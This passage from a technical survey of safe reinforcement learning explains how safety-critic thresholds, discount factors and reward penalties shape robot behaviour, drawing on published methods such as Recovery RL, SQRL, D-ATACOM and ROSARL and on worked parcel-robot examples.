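*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) uses the same kind of critic but trains two policies. The task policy maximises return and ignores safety, while the recovery policy minimises the critic's value. At each step the task policy proposes an action. The robot carries it out if the critic's value for it is at most $\varepsilon$, and otherwise the recovery policy acts.

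Before the robot starts on its task, the critic and the recovery policy learn from recorded accidents. In one simulated task, a gripper has to lift a red block without tipping any block by 15 degrees or more. The researchers recorded 20,000 steps by steering the gripper towards the red block and adding noise to its movements nearby. Of those steps, 363 contained a violation. Recovery RL still worked well with 1,000 recorded steps but got much worse with fewer.

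Suppose the task policy proposes a step forward, but the recovery policy takes over and steps back. If the algorithm records the step back, the task policy never learns what happens when it proposes a step forward, and may keep proposing it. Recovery RL therefore stores the proposed action with the actual outcome, as though stepping forward had moved the robot back. Without this relabelling, the gripper rarely completed its task.

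Thananjeyan and colleagues score each method by its ratio of successes to violations. In simulation, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method, and on a surgical robot it scored about 3 times as high. They tuned $\varepsilon$ and the safety discount for Recovery RL, then used the same values for the competing methods that use a critic, including SQRL. This keeps the critics comparable, but it could put SQRL at a disadvantage if it works best at a different threshold.

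### What a value of 0.2 means

Because of the safety discount, a certain failure $k$ steps ahead has the value $\gamma_{\text{safe}}^k$. The filter blocks an action that makes this failure certain only if

$$\gamma_{\text{safe}}^k>\varepsilon,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad k<\frac{\ln\varepsilon}{\ln\gamma_{\text{safe}}}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and a discount of 0.6, the limit on $k$ is 3.2, so the filter reacts 3 steps before the failure. With a discount of 0.9, it reacts 15 steps before. If a robot needs 5 steps to stop, the filter with the 0.6 discount reacts too late, although both filters have the same threshold.

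The value also mixes how likely a failure is with how soon it will come. At a discount of 0.6, a 36 per cent chance of a fall on the next step has the same value as a certain fall in three steps, because $0.36\times0.6=0.6^3$. The designer may care much more about one than the other, but no choice of $\varepsilon$ can separate them.

Small risks that recur at every step show the largest gap between $\varepsilon$ and a probability. If the robot has the same chance $p$ of falling at each step, the critic's value $V$ satisfies

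$$V=\gamma_{\text{safe}}\big(p+(1-p)V\big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\frac{\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,p}{1-\gamma_{\text{safe}}(1-p)}$$

SQRL's default settings are a risk threshold of $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a discount factor of $\gamma_{\text{safe}}=0.7$. If the chance of falling at each step is $p=0.047$, the critic's value is 0.099, which is just below the threshold. Yet the chance of staying upright for 100 steps is $0.953^{100}$, or less than 1 per cent, because the filter's guarantee covers only the next few steps. The robots in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments did far better than this, presumably because most of their danger was concentrated in a few moments that the critic could recognise.

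Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that with a discount of 1, the critic's value would be the plain probability of ever failing. But a discount that high would also make the filter much harder to use. If a robot has a 1 per cent risk of failing at each step, $V$ is 0.015 at a discount of 0.6, 0.08 at 0.9 and 0.50 at 0.99. At a discount of 0.99, a threshold of 0.2 would block every action, wherever the robot stood. Thananjeyan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they plotted their critics for three navigation tasks. When they raised the discount too far, high values spread from the obstacles across the whole map, and safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

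They tuned both numbers for each task. The table shows the values for the version of Recovery RL that plans with a learned model of the environment, except for the surgical robot, where they ran only the version without such a model. The last column follows from the formula above.

| Task | Safety discount | $\varepsilon$ | Steps of warning before a certain failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 5 |
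| Navigation 2 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Maze | 0.50 | 0.15 | 2 |
| Block lifting | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 |
| Block lifting with a moving obstacle | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8 |
| Maze from camera images | 0.60 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Surgical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 |

The surgical robot and the block-lifting gripper have almost the same warning time, 5 steps and 6, although their thresholds of 0.05 and 0.35 differ by a factor of seven. The value of $\varepsilon$ alone therefore doesn't show how strict each rule is. Tuning seems to have produced a suitable warning time for each task, and the $\varepsilon$ needed to get it depends on the discount.

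### Errors near the cut-off

A small difference in the critic's value can change whether a filter allows an action. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, the filter allows an action with a value of 0.19 and blocks one with a value of 0.21, even though a neural network's error can easily be larger than 0.02. The robot loses a useful action when the critic overestimates the risk, but takes a dangerous one when the critic underestimates it. Training a policy to maximise return tends to push it towards these underestimated actions, because risky shortcuts often yield high returns.

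Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, designed a critic whose correct threshold is known in advance. Their critic predicts a safety reward, so high values are good. The reward is positive in safe states and grows with the distance from danger. The penalty for entering the unsafe region grows with time by exactly enough to cancel discounting, so a distant failure counts as much as an immediate one. They prove that the exact critic's value is above 0 in every state from which the robot can stay safe and below 0 in every state from which it can't, so the threshold should be 0 whatever the task.

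A learned critic only approximates the exact one, and Sue and colleagues say that the guarantee no longer holds for it. They recommend starting the threshold at 0 and raising it until the filter is cautious enough. For a simulated car that had to steer around a forbidden circle, they used a threshold of 67.38, which they found with a hyperparameter sweep. With this threshold, the car completed all its test episodes safely, and their method had the highest return of those that did so. The theory removed the discount from the problem, but the researchers still had to search for a threshold because the learned critic has errors.

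Thananjeyan and colleagues counted how many violations happened while the recovery policy was already in control. In the block-lifting task, more than 95 per cent did, so the critic's value had exceeded the threshold, but either this happened too late or the recovery policy was too weak to help. A lower threshold might have prevented some of these violations. On the surgical robot, none happened under the recovery policy. The critic's value was below the already low threshold of 0.05 at every collision. Lowering the threshold further would have helped only if the critic gave the dangerous actions higher values than the harmless ones.

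Training the critic longer before switching on the filter reduces early mistakes. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for comparing safe-learning methods on driving tasks, includes a warm-up stage in which the critic learns but doesn't filter anything. The method in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) goes further and trains the critic to convergence before it trains the recovery policy, but its threshold is still a hyperparameter.

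### The policy behind the estimate

The critic's value for an action depends on everything the robot does afterwards. Suppose the parcel robot is about to take its first step into the room. If we ignore the discount, a critic that learned from the slow gait gives this step a value of 0.02, and one that learned from the fast gait gives it 0.30. A filter with $\varepsilon=0.1$ allows the step with the first critic and blocks it with the second, even though the step is the same and each critic is correct for its gait.

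SQRL tries to solve this by training the critic on episodes of the filtered policy, since that is the policy the robot will follow. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that data from early, random policies would make even a cautious action look unsafe, because reckless actions followed it. But the filtered policy depends on the threshold $\varepsilon$. When the designer changes $\varepsilon$, the robot behaves differently after each action, so the correct critic values that $\varepsilon$ is compared against change too.

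The implementation departs from this plan. At the start of training, the critic overestimated risk so much that it rejected most safe actions, so Srinivasan and colleagues computed its training targets as if the robot's next action came from the unfiltered policy. The resulting values are for a robot that takes somewhat more risks than the real one, so a given $\varepsilon$ is stricter than its nominal value suggests.

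Moving to a new task changes the policy again. When Srinivasan and colleagues kept training the critic while the four-legged robot learned its faster walk, the return was much higher than with a frozen critic, which they attribute to the critic becoming less pessimistic. In the block-lifting task of Thananjeyan and colleagues, freezing the critic and the recovery policy hurt results much less than skipping their pre-training. How outdated the critic's values become probably depends on how much the policy changes between the two phases.

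Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, replace the absolute threshold with a relative one. They choose a backup policy $\mu$ that is safe from the starting position, and they override an action only if it is riskier than handing over to $\mu$ at once:

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{safe}}(s,\mu)>\eta$$

One argument against thresholds like those of SQRL and Recovery RL is that they can be too conservative where the backup policy can't help. Suppose the robot is already tipping over and will fall with a probability of 0.9 whatever the backup policy does. An absolute threshold of 0.1 blocks the robot's own attempt to save itself. A relative rule, which compares the risk of the attempt with that of the backup, allows it because the attempt is no riskier.

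The relative threshold has a natural value, $\eta=0$, at which the filtered robot is at least as safe as the backup policy if the critic is exact. Wagener and colleagues show that a larger $\eta$ can add up to $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ to the failure probability. At $\gamma=0.99$, a threshold of 0.001 can add up to 0.1, and at 0.01 the bound reaches 1 and is no longer informative. The designer also has to supply the backup policy, and if that policy often fails, the filtered robot may too.

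Their analysis also bounds how much return can be lost to filtering. If the best policy would trigger the filter with a probability of 0.1, the learned policy may fall short of it by up to 20 per cent of the largest possible return, even if the learning algorithm works perfectly. This happens because the filter keeps the agent away from states where it could earn the missing return.

### Data that the filter removes

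The filter also limits the data the critic can learn from. Suppose the critic gives the parcel robot's medium gait a value of 0.25, although its true risk is 0.10. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ the robot never walks at medium speed, so it collects no data that could correct the estimate, and the error may last throughout training. If the critic had given the fast gait a value of 0.15, the robot would have used it, fallen in about three episodes out of ten and corrected the error. Accidents therefore correct underestimates, but overestimates can persist, and a stricter threshold prevents more of them from being corrected.

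*Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Günster, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports this loop in a simulated air-hockey task. A three-joint robot arm had to hit a puck into a goal without touching the sides of the table or exceeding its joint limits. The paper's method, D-ATACOM, uses a known model of the robot's movements to convert each of the policy's actions into one that respects a learned constraint.

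Their critic estimates the discounted total amount by which the robot will exceed its limits in future, not the probability that it will exceed them. It also learns the spread of this amount, so the constraint can apply to the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst outcomes. The robot may act only where the CVaR is at most a threshold $\delta$. Ideally $\delta$ would be 0, but the network's output is always slightly positive, so a threshold of 0 would prevent the robot from acting at all.

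With a low fixed $\delta$, the robot explored little and its return rose slowly. It also took longer to become safe, because the lack of exploration slowed the critic's learning. With a high fixed $\delta$, the robot explored freely but violated its limits more. Neither result depends on a fault specific to this task. Air hockey is a mild test in one respect, though, because the best way to score stays within the limits. With a good threshold, the robot therefore doesn't have to give up much return.

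D-ATACOM adjusts $\delta$ after every episode. For each step $i$ of the episode, let $G_i$ be the discounted violation that actually followed and $R_i$ the CVaR that the critic predicted. The designer sets a budget $d$ for the discounted violation. The algorithm then changes $\delta$ to reduce

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i}\ell\big(G_i-d,\;R_i-\delta\big)$$

where $H$ is the length of the episode and $\ell$ is the Huber loss, which squares small differences but gives large ones less weight. If the differences are small, the minimum is at

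$$\delta=d+\text{average of }(R_i-G_i)$$

The threshold is the budget plus the amount by which the critic's prediction exceeds the actual violation. With a budget of 1, an average prediction of 5 and an average violation of 3, $\delta$ moves towards 3. If the average violation rises to 4.5 while the prediction stays the same, $\delta$ moves towards 1.5. Early in training, when the critic overestimates violations, the rule loosens the threshold so that the robot can collect the data it needs. In the air-hockey test, $\delta$ started high and settled at a lower value, and the robot learned quickly with few violations.

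A second gap in the data appears as the robot gets safer, because new safe steps push old accidents out of its limited memory. The critic may then become too optimistic. The rule helps with this gap but isn't enough by itself, so Günster and colleagues also keep accidents in a separate memory and mix some of them into every batch of training data.

The designer no longer chooses $\delta$ but still has to choose the budget $d$, and setting it too low can stop the robot from doing its task. In another task, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a target. With budgets of 0.1 and 5, which the cart could not meet, $\delta$ fell towards zero and the cart balanced the pole at its starting position. The researchers used a budget of 40 for their main results. A Lagrangian method was much less sensitive to the budget, because when it cannot meet the budget, it penalises violations more heavily but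 does not rule out the actions. Günster and colleagues add that where safety is critical, a robot that stops may be preferable to one that carries on and breaks its limits.

### The threshold as a control

Srinivasan and colleagues see the dependence on $\varepsilon$ as an advantage. Failures are more serious in some applications than in others, so a designer needs a way to set how much risk the agent takes. In their lava-pit test, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.2 made the agent take the bridge instead of the detour, as intended.

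They list a safety discount of 0.65 for this environment. At that discount, raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.2 also cuts the warning before an inevitable failure from 6 steps to 3, in episodes of 30 steps. The agent may have crossed the bridge because it accepted a higher risk or because the critic's values no longer flagged the pits early enough. Observing two routes at two thresholds isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, or to show where between 0.05 and 0.2 the behaviour changes.

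Recovery RL gives better evidence that the exact threshold need not matter much. Thananjeyan and colleagues repeated the block-lifting task with several settings, running each setting ten times. With the discount fixed, Recovery RL kept violations fairly low and still completed the task over a range of $\varepsilon$. The competing methods were more sensitive to the size of their penalty.

The formula for failures that are certain to happen suggests why. At a discount of 0.6, the critic's values one, two and three steps before the failure are 0.6, 0.36 and 0.216, so any threshold $\varepsilon$ from 0.22 to 0.35 makes the filter react two steps ahead. At a discount of 0.9, the values are closer together, and raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.22 to 0.35 shortens the warning from 14 steps to 9. Real critics don't follow the formula exactly, but a low discount should make the threshold easier to set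 for the same reason, as long as the robot can recover in the few steps that remain.

A designer with a safe place to test can therefore fix the critic's discount factor, try several thresholds and keep one from the middle of the range that works. If they later change the discount factor or retrain the critic on a different policy, they have to search for a threshold again.

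## Putting safety into the reward with a fixed penalty

A designer can avoid setting a cost limit or risk threshold by subtracting a penalty for unsafe events from the reward. The agent then maximises a single quantity, and the learning algorithm may consider every policy. The penalty is usually either a fixed deduction for each unit of cost or one large deduction when the agent enters an unsafe state and the episode ends. In both cases, the designer has to choose the size of the penalty.

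### What each weight selects

With a penalty weight $w$, the agent receives $r-wc$ at each step and looks for the policy with the highest $J_r(\pi)-w\,J_c(\pi)$. The parcel robot's slow gait scores $4-0.02w$, the medium gait $8-0.10w$ and the fast gait $10-0.30w$. The robot therefore walks fast if $w$ is below 10, at medium speed if it is between 10 and 50, and slowly if it is above 50. With a Lagrange multiplier, the robot switches gaits at the same two values, but a fixed weight stays constant during training. It therefore avoids the oscillations of learned multipliers, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, attribute to phase lag and sensitive parameters.

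The robot's behavior changes in jumps as the penalty weight $w$ increases. Raising $w$ from 9 to 11 cuts its falls from 30 to 10 per hundred episodes, but weights of 12 and 48 produce the same gait. A designer who tries only 12, 24 and 48 might therefore conclude that the weight hardly matters.

The switching points also move whenever the reward changes. Suppose customers start paying more for quick deliveries, and the return of the fast gait rises from 10 to 12. The robot now walks fast at every weight below 20. A designer who had set $w$ to 15 would see three times as many falls, although the robot and the floor have not changed. With a cost limit of 0.10, the robot would still use the medium gait.

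*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) compares this kind of penalty with methods that follow a cost limit. Its six tasks run on the Doom video game engine, and the agent sees only the screen image. In Collateral Damage, it fires rockets at moving targets and incurs a cost when it harms bystanders. In Remedy Rush, it collects health items and incurs a cost when it picks up poison. The penalised agent subtracts cost from its reward, while the PID Lagrangian agent adjusts a multiplier to meet a cost limit. The table shows averages over five seeds after 500 million training steps, with rewards measured before cost is subtracted.

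| Task and difficulty level | Reward with penalty | Cost with penalty | Reward with PID Lagrangian | Cost with PID Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral Damage, 1 | 68.71 | 24.04 | 43.27 | 5.03 |
| Collateral Damage, 2 | 21.86 | 8.19 | 27.23 | 5.12 |
| Collateral Damage, 3 | 3.93 | 1.35 | 14.51 | 4.97 |
| Remedy Rush, 1 | 28.21 | 6.75 | 38.19 | 4.90 |
| Remedy Rush, 2 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 32.92 | 5.15 |
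| Remedy Rush, 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 13.51 | 5.14 |

The PID agent kept its cost near 5 at every level. In Collateral Damage, the penalised agent had almost five times that cost at the easiest level and about a quarter of it at the hardest. At the two harder levels of Remedy Rush, the penalised agent collected almost nothing, good or bad.

The penalty worked very well at level 2 of a third task, Armament Burden, in which the agent carries weapons to a base and incurs a cost for exceeding its carrying capacity. The penalised agent had a reward of 7.59 and a cost of 6.20, compared with 4.24 and 99.59 for an agent that ignored the cost, and 5.50 and 50.30 for the PID agent. An overloaded agent moves slowly, so the penalty probably helped with the task itself. At level 3, though, the penalised agent's reward was 0.04.

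### Policies that no weight can select

Suppose the robot has a fourth gait, brisk, with a return of 8.3 and a cost of 0.15. If the robot has to use the same gait in every episode, perhaps because an inspector must approve it, brisk is the best choice under a cost limit of 0.15. The fast gait exceeds the limit, and the medium gait returns only 8. But no weight $w$ gives brisk the highest score, because it scores higher than medium only if $w$ is below 6, and higher than fast only if $w$ is above 11.3.

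For a given weight $w$, the policy with the highest penalised return is the last one touched by a line of slope $w$ as it slides up the plot of return against cost. The brisk gait lies 0.2 below the segment that joins medium and fast, so a line of any slope passes it before reaching the better of those two, and no weight selects it.

If the robot may switch gaits between episodes, it can do better than the brisk gait. Walking fast in one episode out of four and at medium speed in the rest gives an average cost of 0.15 and an average return of 8.5. At $w=10$ this mixture has the highest score, 7, but so do the medium gait, the fast gait and every other mixture of the two. Maximizing the score therefore doesn't favor the one mixture that just meets the limit.

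This only appears to conflict with a theorem in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019). If $g(\nu)$ is the highest value of the Lagrangian at multiplier $\nu$, the duality gap is the minimum of $g(\nu)$ minus the best return under the limit. With $d=0.15$, the minimum is 8.5, at $\nu=10$. A robot that must use one gait can reach a return of only 8.3, which leaves a gap of 0.2, but the gap is zero if it can mix gaits.

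Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero in every CMDP with bounded rewards and costs, provided that some policy meets the limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). They describe each policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time that it spends on each state-action pair:

$$\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

Return and cost are both linear in $\rho$, and the set of possible occupation measures is convex, so it contains every weighted average of its members. If two policies are the best for two different cost limits, some policy has the occupation measure halfway between theirs, and its return and cost are also halfway between. The best return at the midpoint of the two limits is therefore at least the average of the two best returns. This makes the best return a concave function of the limit, and Slater's condition then ensures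 that some multiplier brings $g$ down to the best return.

Paternain and colleagues conclude that weights and limits trace the same Pareto front, but add that the relation between the two is complicated and that a limit is often much simpler to specify. They extend the result to neural networks that can approximate any policy closely enough. The approximation has to be very good if the agent looks far ahead, because an error of $\epsilon$ in the action probabilities can shift the occupation measure by up to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.01 can shift it by up to 1, where the largest possible shift is 2.

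The theorem guarantees that the right multiplier gives the right best return, but not that an agent trained with that multiplier learns the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), by the same four researchers, illustrates this with an agent that moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and at a site it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site, and as much of the rest as possible at the base. One optimal policy is to choose between the two available moves with equal odds, which divides the time equally between the three places.

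Suppose the agent earns 1 for each step at the base and, for each step at a site, that site's fixed weight. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the sites. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent stays at that site forever. If both weights are exactly 1, all policies earn the same, including the optimal and the worst.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore let the weights vary while the agent works. During training, the agent receives the weights as part of its state and learns what to do for each combination. After training, each weight rises while the agent is behind on its requirement and falls while the agent is ahead, so the weight records the shortfall. In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions, respectively. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs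 of 200,000 steps.

A parcel robot of this kind would keep switching gaits in operation, as it does during Lagrangian training. With $d=0.15$, it would walk fast in about a quarter of its episodes, as it should. The designer no longer has to find a weight but must again supply the cost limit.

### A deduction large enough to outweigh any gain

The second form of penalty, a large deduction for entering an unsafe state, suits dangers that the agent should avoid entirely. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) worked out how large the deduction has to be. They assume deterministic dynamics, so an action in a given state always has the same result. The engineer lists the unsafe states, such as those in which a car hits a pedestrian. Other states are irrecoverable, such as those in which the car hasn't hit anyone yet but is too close and too fast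 to stop. The engineer doesn't have to list these, but Thomas and colleagues assume that the accident follows within $H^*$ steps, whatever the agent does. For the car, $H^*$ is at most the time it takes to brake to a standstill.

To find the size of the penalty, they suppose that the agent stays in the unsafe state for ever and pays the terminal penalty $C$ at every step. They then compare the best case for an agent that can no longer avoid the accident with the worst case for one that can. The first agent earns at most $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps and pays $C$ from then on. Compared with earning $r_{\max}$ for ever, it loses $r_{\max}+C$ at every step after the accident, so its return is at most

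$$\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}-\gamma^{H^*}\,\frac{r_{\max}+C}{1-\gamma}$$

The second agent can stay safe for ever, which earns it at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The safe action is better if the first value is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by $1-\gamma$ gives

$$r_{\max}-\gamma^{H^*}(r_{\max}+C)<r_{\min}$$

and solving for $C$ gives the bound:

$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}$$

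For rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, $C$ must exceed 1.21 if $H^*$ is 10 and 4.46 if it is 100. This penalty applies at every step after the accident, forever. If the episode ends with the accident, the designer must instead deduct the whole discounted sum at once, which is $C/(1-\gamma)$, or about 121 and 446. Deducting 1.21 only once would make the penalty a hundred times too small.

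A short-sighted agent may need a far larger penalty, because it discounts the accident more heavily. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $H^*=100$, the single deduction would have to exceed 750,000.

The bound also applies to tasks in which every step has a negative reward. Suppose the robot receives −1 per step until it delivers the parcel. If a fall ends the episode without a penalty, the robot may get the highest return by falling immediately. With $r_{\max}=r_{\min}=-1$, the bound requires $C>1$, so staying in the unsafe state must be worse than continuing the task. Many standard robot tasks avoid the problem with a constant bonus for staying upright. Thomas and colleagues removed this bonus from three of their test tasks because it already contains part of the safety objective.

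In most tasks a smaller penalty would be enough, because the bound assumes that a safe agent earns the worst possible reward at every step. If a safe robot can always earn at least 0.5 per step, $C$ can be 0.37 instead of 4.46 at $H^*=100$.

Thomas and colleagues built the bound into an algorithm that learns a model of the robot's movements and uses it to predict 10 steps ahead. The algorithm recomputes $C$ during training from the highest and lowest rewards so far. They tested it with the same settings on four simulated robots. Its return was similar to or better than that of competing methods, including SQRL and Recovery RL, with a fraction of the violations. The competing methods don't use such a model, but the model can't be the whole explanation, because the same algorithm with $C=0$ also had more violations. The researchers had to tune a safety discount, a risk threshold and, in most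 cases, a multiplier or penalty for the competing methods. The best multiplier setting for the plain Lagrangian method was 1000 on two of the robots and 1 on the other two.

In this algorithm, the designer chooses the number of steps to look ahead instead of $C$. This number should be at least $H^*$. If it is too small, the penalty may be too low and the model's predictions may stop before the accident. If it is too large, the model's errors accumulate. Thomas and colleagues tried 5 and 10 and kept 10, which worked slightly better. An engineer can often estimate a delay more easily than the right value of a weight, because a delay has a physical meaning and can be estimated from, for example, a braking distance.

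The theoretical guarantee does not apply to the experiments. The proof requires the agent to judge each action by the worst outcome possible under the model. In practice this made the agent too cautious to explore, so Thomas and colleagues used the average outcome instead.

### When every larger penalty works too

A designer who isn't sure of $H^*$ may want to choose a much larger penalty. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that this does not make the optimal policy worse under similar assumptions. The dynamics must be deterministic and the rewards bounded, and an agent that can no longer avoid failure must fail within a fixed time. Then, for every penalty above some finite value $p^*$, the optimal policies never fail from any state where failure is avoidable, and they have the highest return among all policies that never fail. The formula for $p^*$ uses the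 same comparison as the bound of Thomas and colleagues. For rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a delay of 10 steps, it gives about 124 for a single deduction, close to the 121 above.

Larger penalties do no harm because the optimal agent never incurs them. Doubling the penalty lowers the value of the doomed states but doesn't change the value of the safe states, so the ranking of the safe policies stays the same. The parcel robot, in contrast, sometimes falls with every gait, so any change in $w$ changes every gait's score.

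The result therefore holds only if the permitted risk is exactly zero. In a small example by Massiani and colleagues, an agent chooses between a safe action that earns nothing and one that earns a reward but leads to failure. They set the risk limit so that the best policy takes the second action with 10 per cent probability. The agent always takes that action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of taking it gives the same expected return. As with the mixture of gaits, no penalty makes the policy that the designer wants the only optimal one.

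The size of $p^*$ depends on the task rewards. Massiani and colleagues show this with a simplified satellite that has to reach a certain distance from a planet without crashing or drifting out of radio range. If the satellite earns a reward of 1 only when it is at rest at the right distance, any penalty above zero is enough. But designers often prefer rewards that guide the agent earlier in training. A reward of 1 for being near the right distance at any speed raises the necessary penalty to 111, because the satellite can collect the reward as it flies past on its way to a crash. A deduction for high speed and thruster use raises it to 136, because safe states may now have negative values. Changing the task reward can therefore make a previously sufficient penalty too small.

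Massiani and colleagues also advise designers to penalise failure as early as possible. In another example, a robot can drive off a shelf and break when it hits the floor. With their settings, the necessary penalty is 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time but 39 if it takes three. If the designer ends the episode and applies the penalty as soon as the robot leaves the shelf, the length of the fall no longer affects the penalty needed.

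### Failures that happen by chance

Neither proof covers the parcel robot, because it can fall by chance with any gait. If it can also stand still, with a return of 0 and a cost of 0, the weight has a third switching point. The slow gait scores $4-0.02w$, which is below zero when $w$ exceeds 200, so above that weight the robot stands still and delivers nothing. This is the correct policy for a designer who accepts no falls, because it is the only one without risk.

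Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to systems with noise as long as the agent can stay safe regardless of the noise. If it can't, they expect a penalty to harm performance and recommend a constraint that allows some risk.

Thomas and colleagues outline an extension of their bound to random dynamics in an appendix. An action counts as safe if the agent can afterwards keep the probability of ever failing below $p$. They assume that any other action leads to failure within $H$ steps with a probability of at least $q$. Their bound on $C$ divides by $q\gamma^H-p$, so it requires $q\gamma^H>p$. They also note that $q$ can't exceed $p$, which contradicts this requirement when the discount factor is below 1. The underlying problem is that a safe action and an unsafe one can have almost the same risk. With $p=0.10$, an action with a risk of 0.099 counts as safe and one with a risk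 of 0.101 does not. The closer two such risks are, the larger the penalty has to be to outweigh a given difference in reward, so the required penalty has no upper limit.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, avoid this by measuring how far apart the risks of different policies are. They do not ask for a risk of zero or below a chosen $p$, but for the policy with the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state. They replace the reward on entering an unsafe state with what they call the Minmax penalty:

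$$\bar R=\min\Big(R_{\min},\;(R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{\kappa}\Big)$$

Here $D$ is the longest expected time that any policy needs to finish an episode, and $\kappa$ measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. Each pair of policies has a state in which their probabilities of a safe ending differ most, and $\kappa$ is the smallest of these maximum differences over all pairs.

Suppose the parcel robot needs at most 50 steps to cross the room and its rewards lie between −1 and 1. The slow and medium gaits have the closest risks, 0.02 and 0.10, so $\kappa$ is 0.08 and the penalty is $-2\times50/0.08=-1250$. If the robot had another gait with a risk of 0.021, $\kappa$ would be 0.001 and the penalty would be −100,000. The robot could not learn to stand still, because the theory assumes that a policy that never finishes has an infinitely bad return.

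Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that any harsher penalty makes the optimal policy safe in their sense. Their claim that any milder penalty makes it unsafe, whatever the rewards, seems too strong. The parcel robot already chooses the slow gait when the deduction is just over 50, and in their own four-state example a milder penalty was enough in some cases.

An agent can't easily measure $D$ or $\kappa$, so the practical algorithm instead records the highest and lowest values that the agent's value function has predicted so far. It sets the penalty to the lowest minus the highest, or to the lowest reward so far if that is lower. This amounts to setting $\kappa$ to 1, as if the environment were deterministic. If the agent keeps having accidents, its predictions get worse and the penalty grows. But the penalty can never shrink, so a single extreme prediction early in training could leave it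 permanently too large.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the algorithm on a harder version of a Safety Gym task, in which a small robot has to reach a goal and any collision ends the episode. The robot had far fewer collisions than with CPO or a Lagrangian method, both with a cost limit of 0, the best limit the researchers found for them. Its return was lower, and the researchers describe its routes as very risk-averse, because the method treats every unsafe state as equally bad. A designer can't specify that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a child. The researchers suggest adding weights to allow this, but the weights would need tuning.

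### Large penalties and slow learning

The theory describes the optimal policy, but an agent has to find that policy by trial and error, and a large penalty can slow this down. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties between −5 and 0 in a grid world where the agent has to walk around lava and sometimes slips. With small penalties, the agent learned to take unsafe routes, and with large ones it took longer to settle on a policy. When Thomas and colleagues fixed $C$ by hand, a larger value led to substantially fewer violations but slower progress in the task.

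The parcel robot shows how learning can stop entirely. At $w=100$ the slow gait scores 2 and standing still scores 0. But a robot that is only starting to learn may fall in half of its attempts, and its average score would then be −46 even if it collected the full return of 4 each time. With that return, walking scores better than standing still only when the robot falls in fewer than 4 per cent of its attempts, and it can't reach that level of skill if it has stopped trying to walk. Something similar may have happened at the harder levels of Remedy Rush, where the reward and the cost were both almost zero.

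Large penalties also make values harder to estimate. In the example with $H^*=100$, values range from −446 for an immediate accident to +100 for the best possible safe policy. Two safe policies may differ by 1 or 2, less than half a per cent of this range, and a neural network can easily make larger errors. Massiani and colleagues point out that their proof doesn't hold for neural networks. A network doesn't store the value of each state separately, so changing the penalty for doomed states also affects its estimates for safe ones. Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, although their theorem sets no upper limit.

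Engineers looked early on for ways to make agents safe without changing the reward. Thomas and colleagues cite a 2018 method by Dalal and colleagues that adds a layer on top of the policy to correct each action that would lead to danger. This layer restricts the agent's actions, as a safety critic's filter does.

### Penalties that start when a budget runs out

In tasks where some cost is acceptable, a designer can make the penalty depend on the cost the agent has already incurred. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost to the agent's state and penalises the reward once the constraint is violated. A robot allowed 25 collisions receives no penalty for the first 25. Because its state includes the collisions so far, it can take risks early in an episode and become careful later.

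A related method by Sootla and colleagues sets the reward to minus infinity as soon as the budget is exhausted. The aim is to keep every episode within the budget, which is stricter than keeping the average within it. In the Doom tasks of Tomilin and colleagues, an agent trained with this method still exceeded the limit in several cases. At the hardest level of Volcanic Venture, where the agent jumps between platforms above lava, its cost was 246.80, while the costs of the Lagrangian agents stayed close to 50.

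*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) replaces the infinite penalty with a bounded one. At each step, the agent receives the change in a potential, which is a function of the remaining budget. Over many steps, the intermediate terms in the sum of these changes cancel, so the total depends only on the budget remaining at the start and at the end. This makes it possible to prove bounds on both the lost return and the violations. As with a cost limit, the designer has to choose the budget before training.

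## Shaping the reward with a safety critic instead of setting a limit

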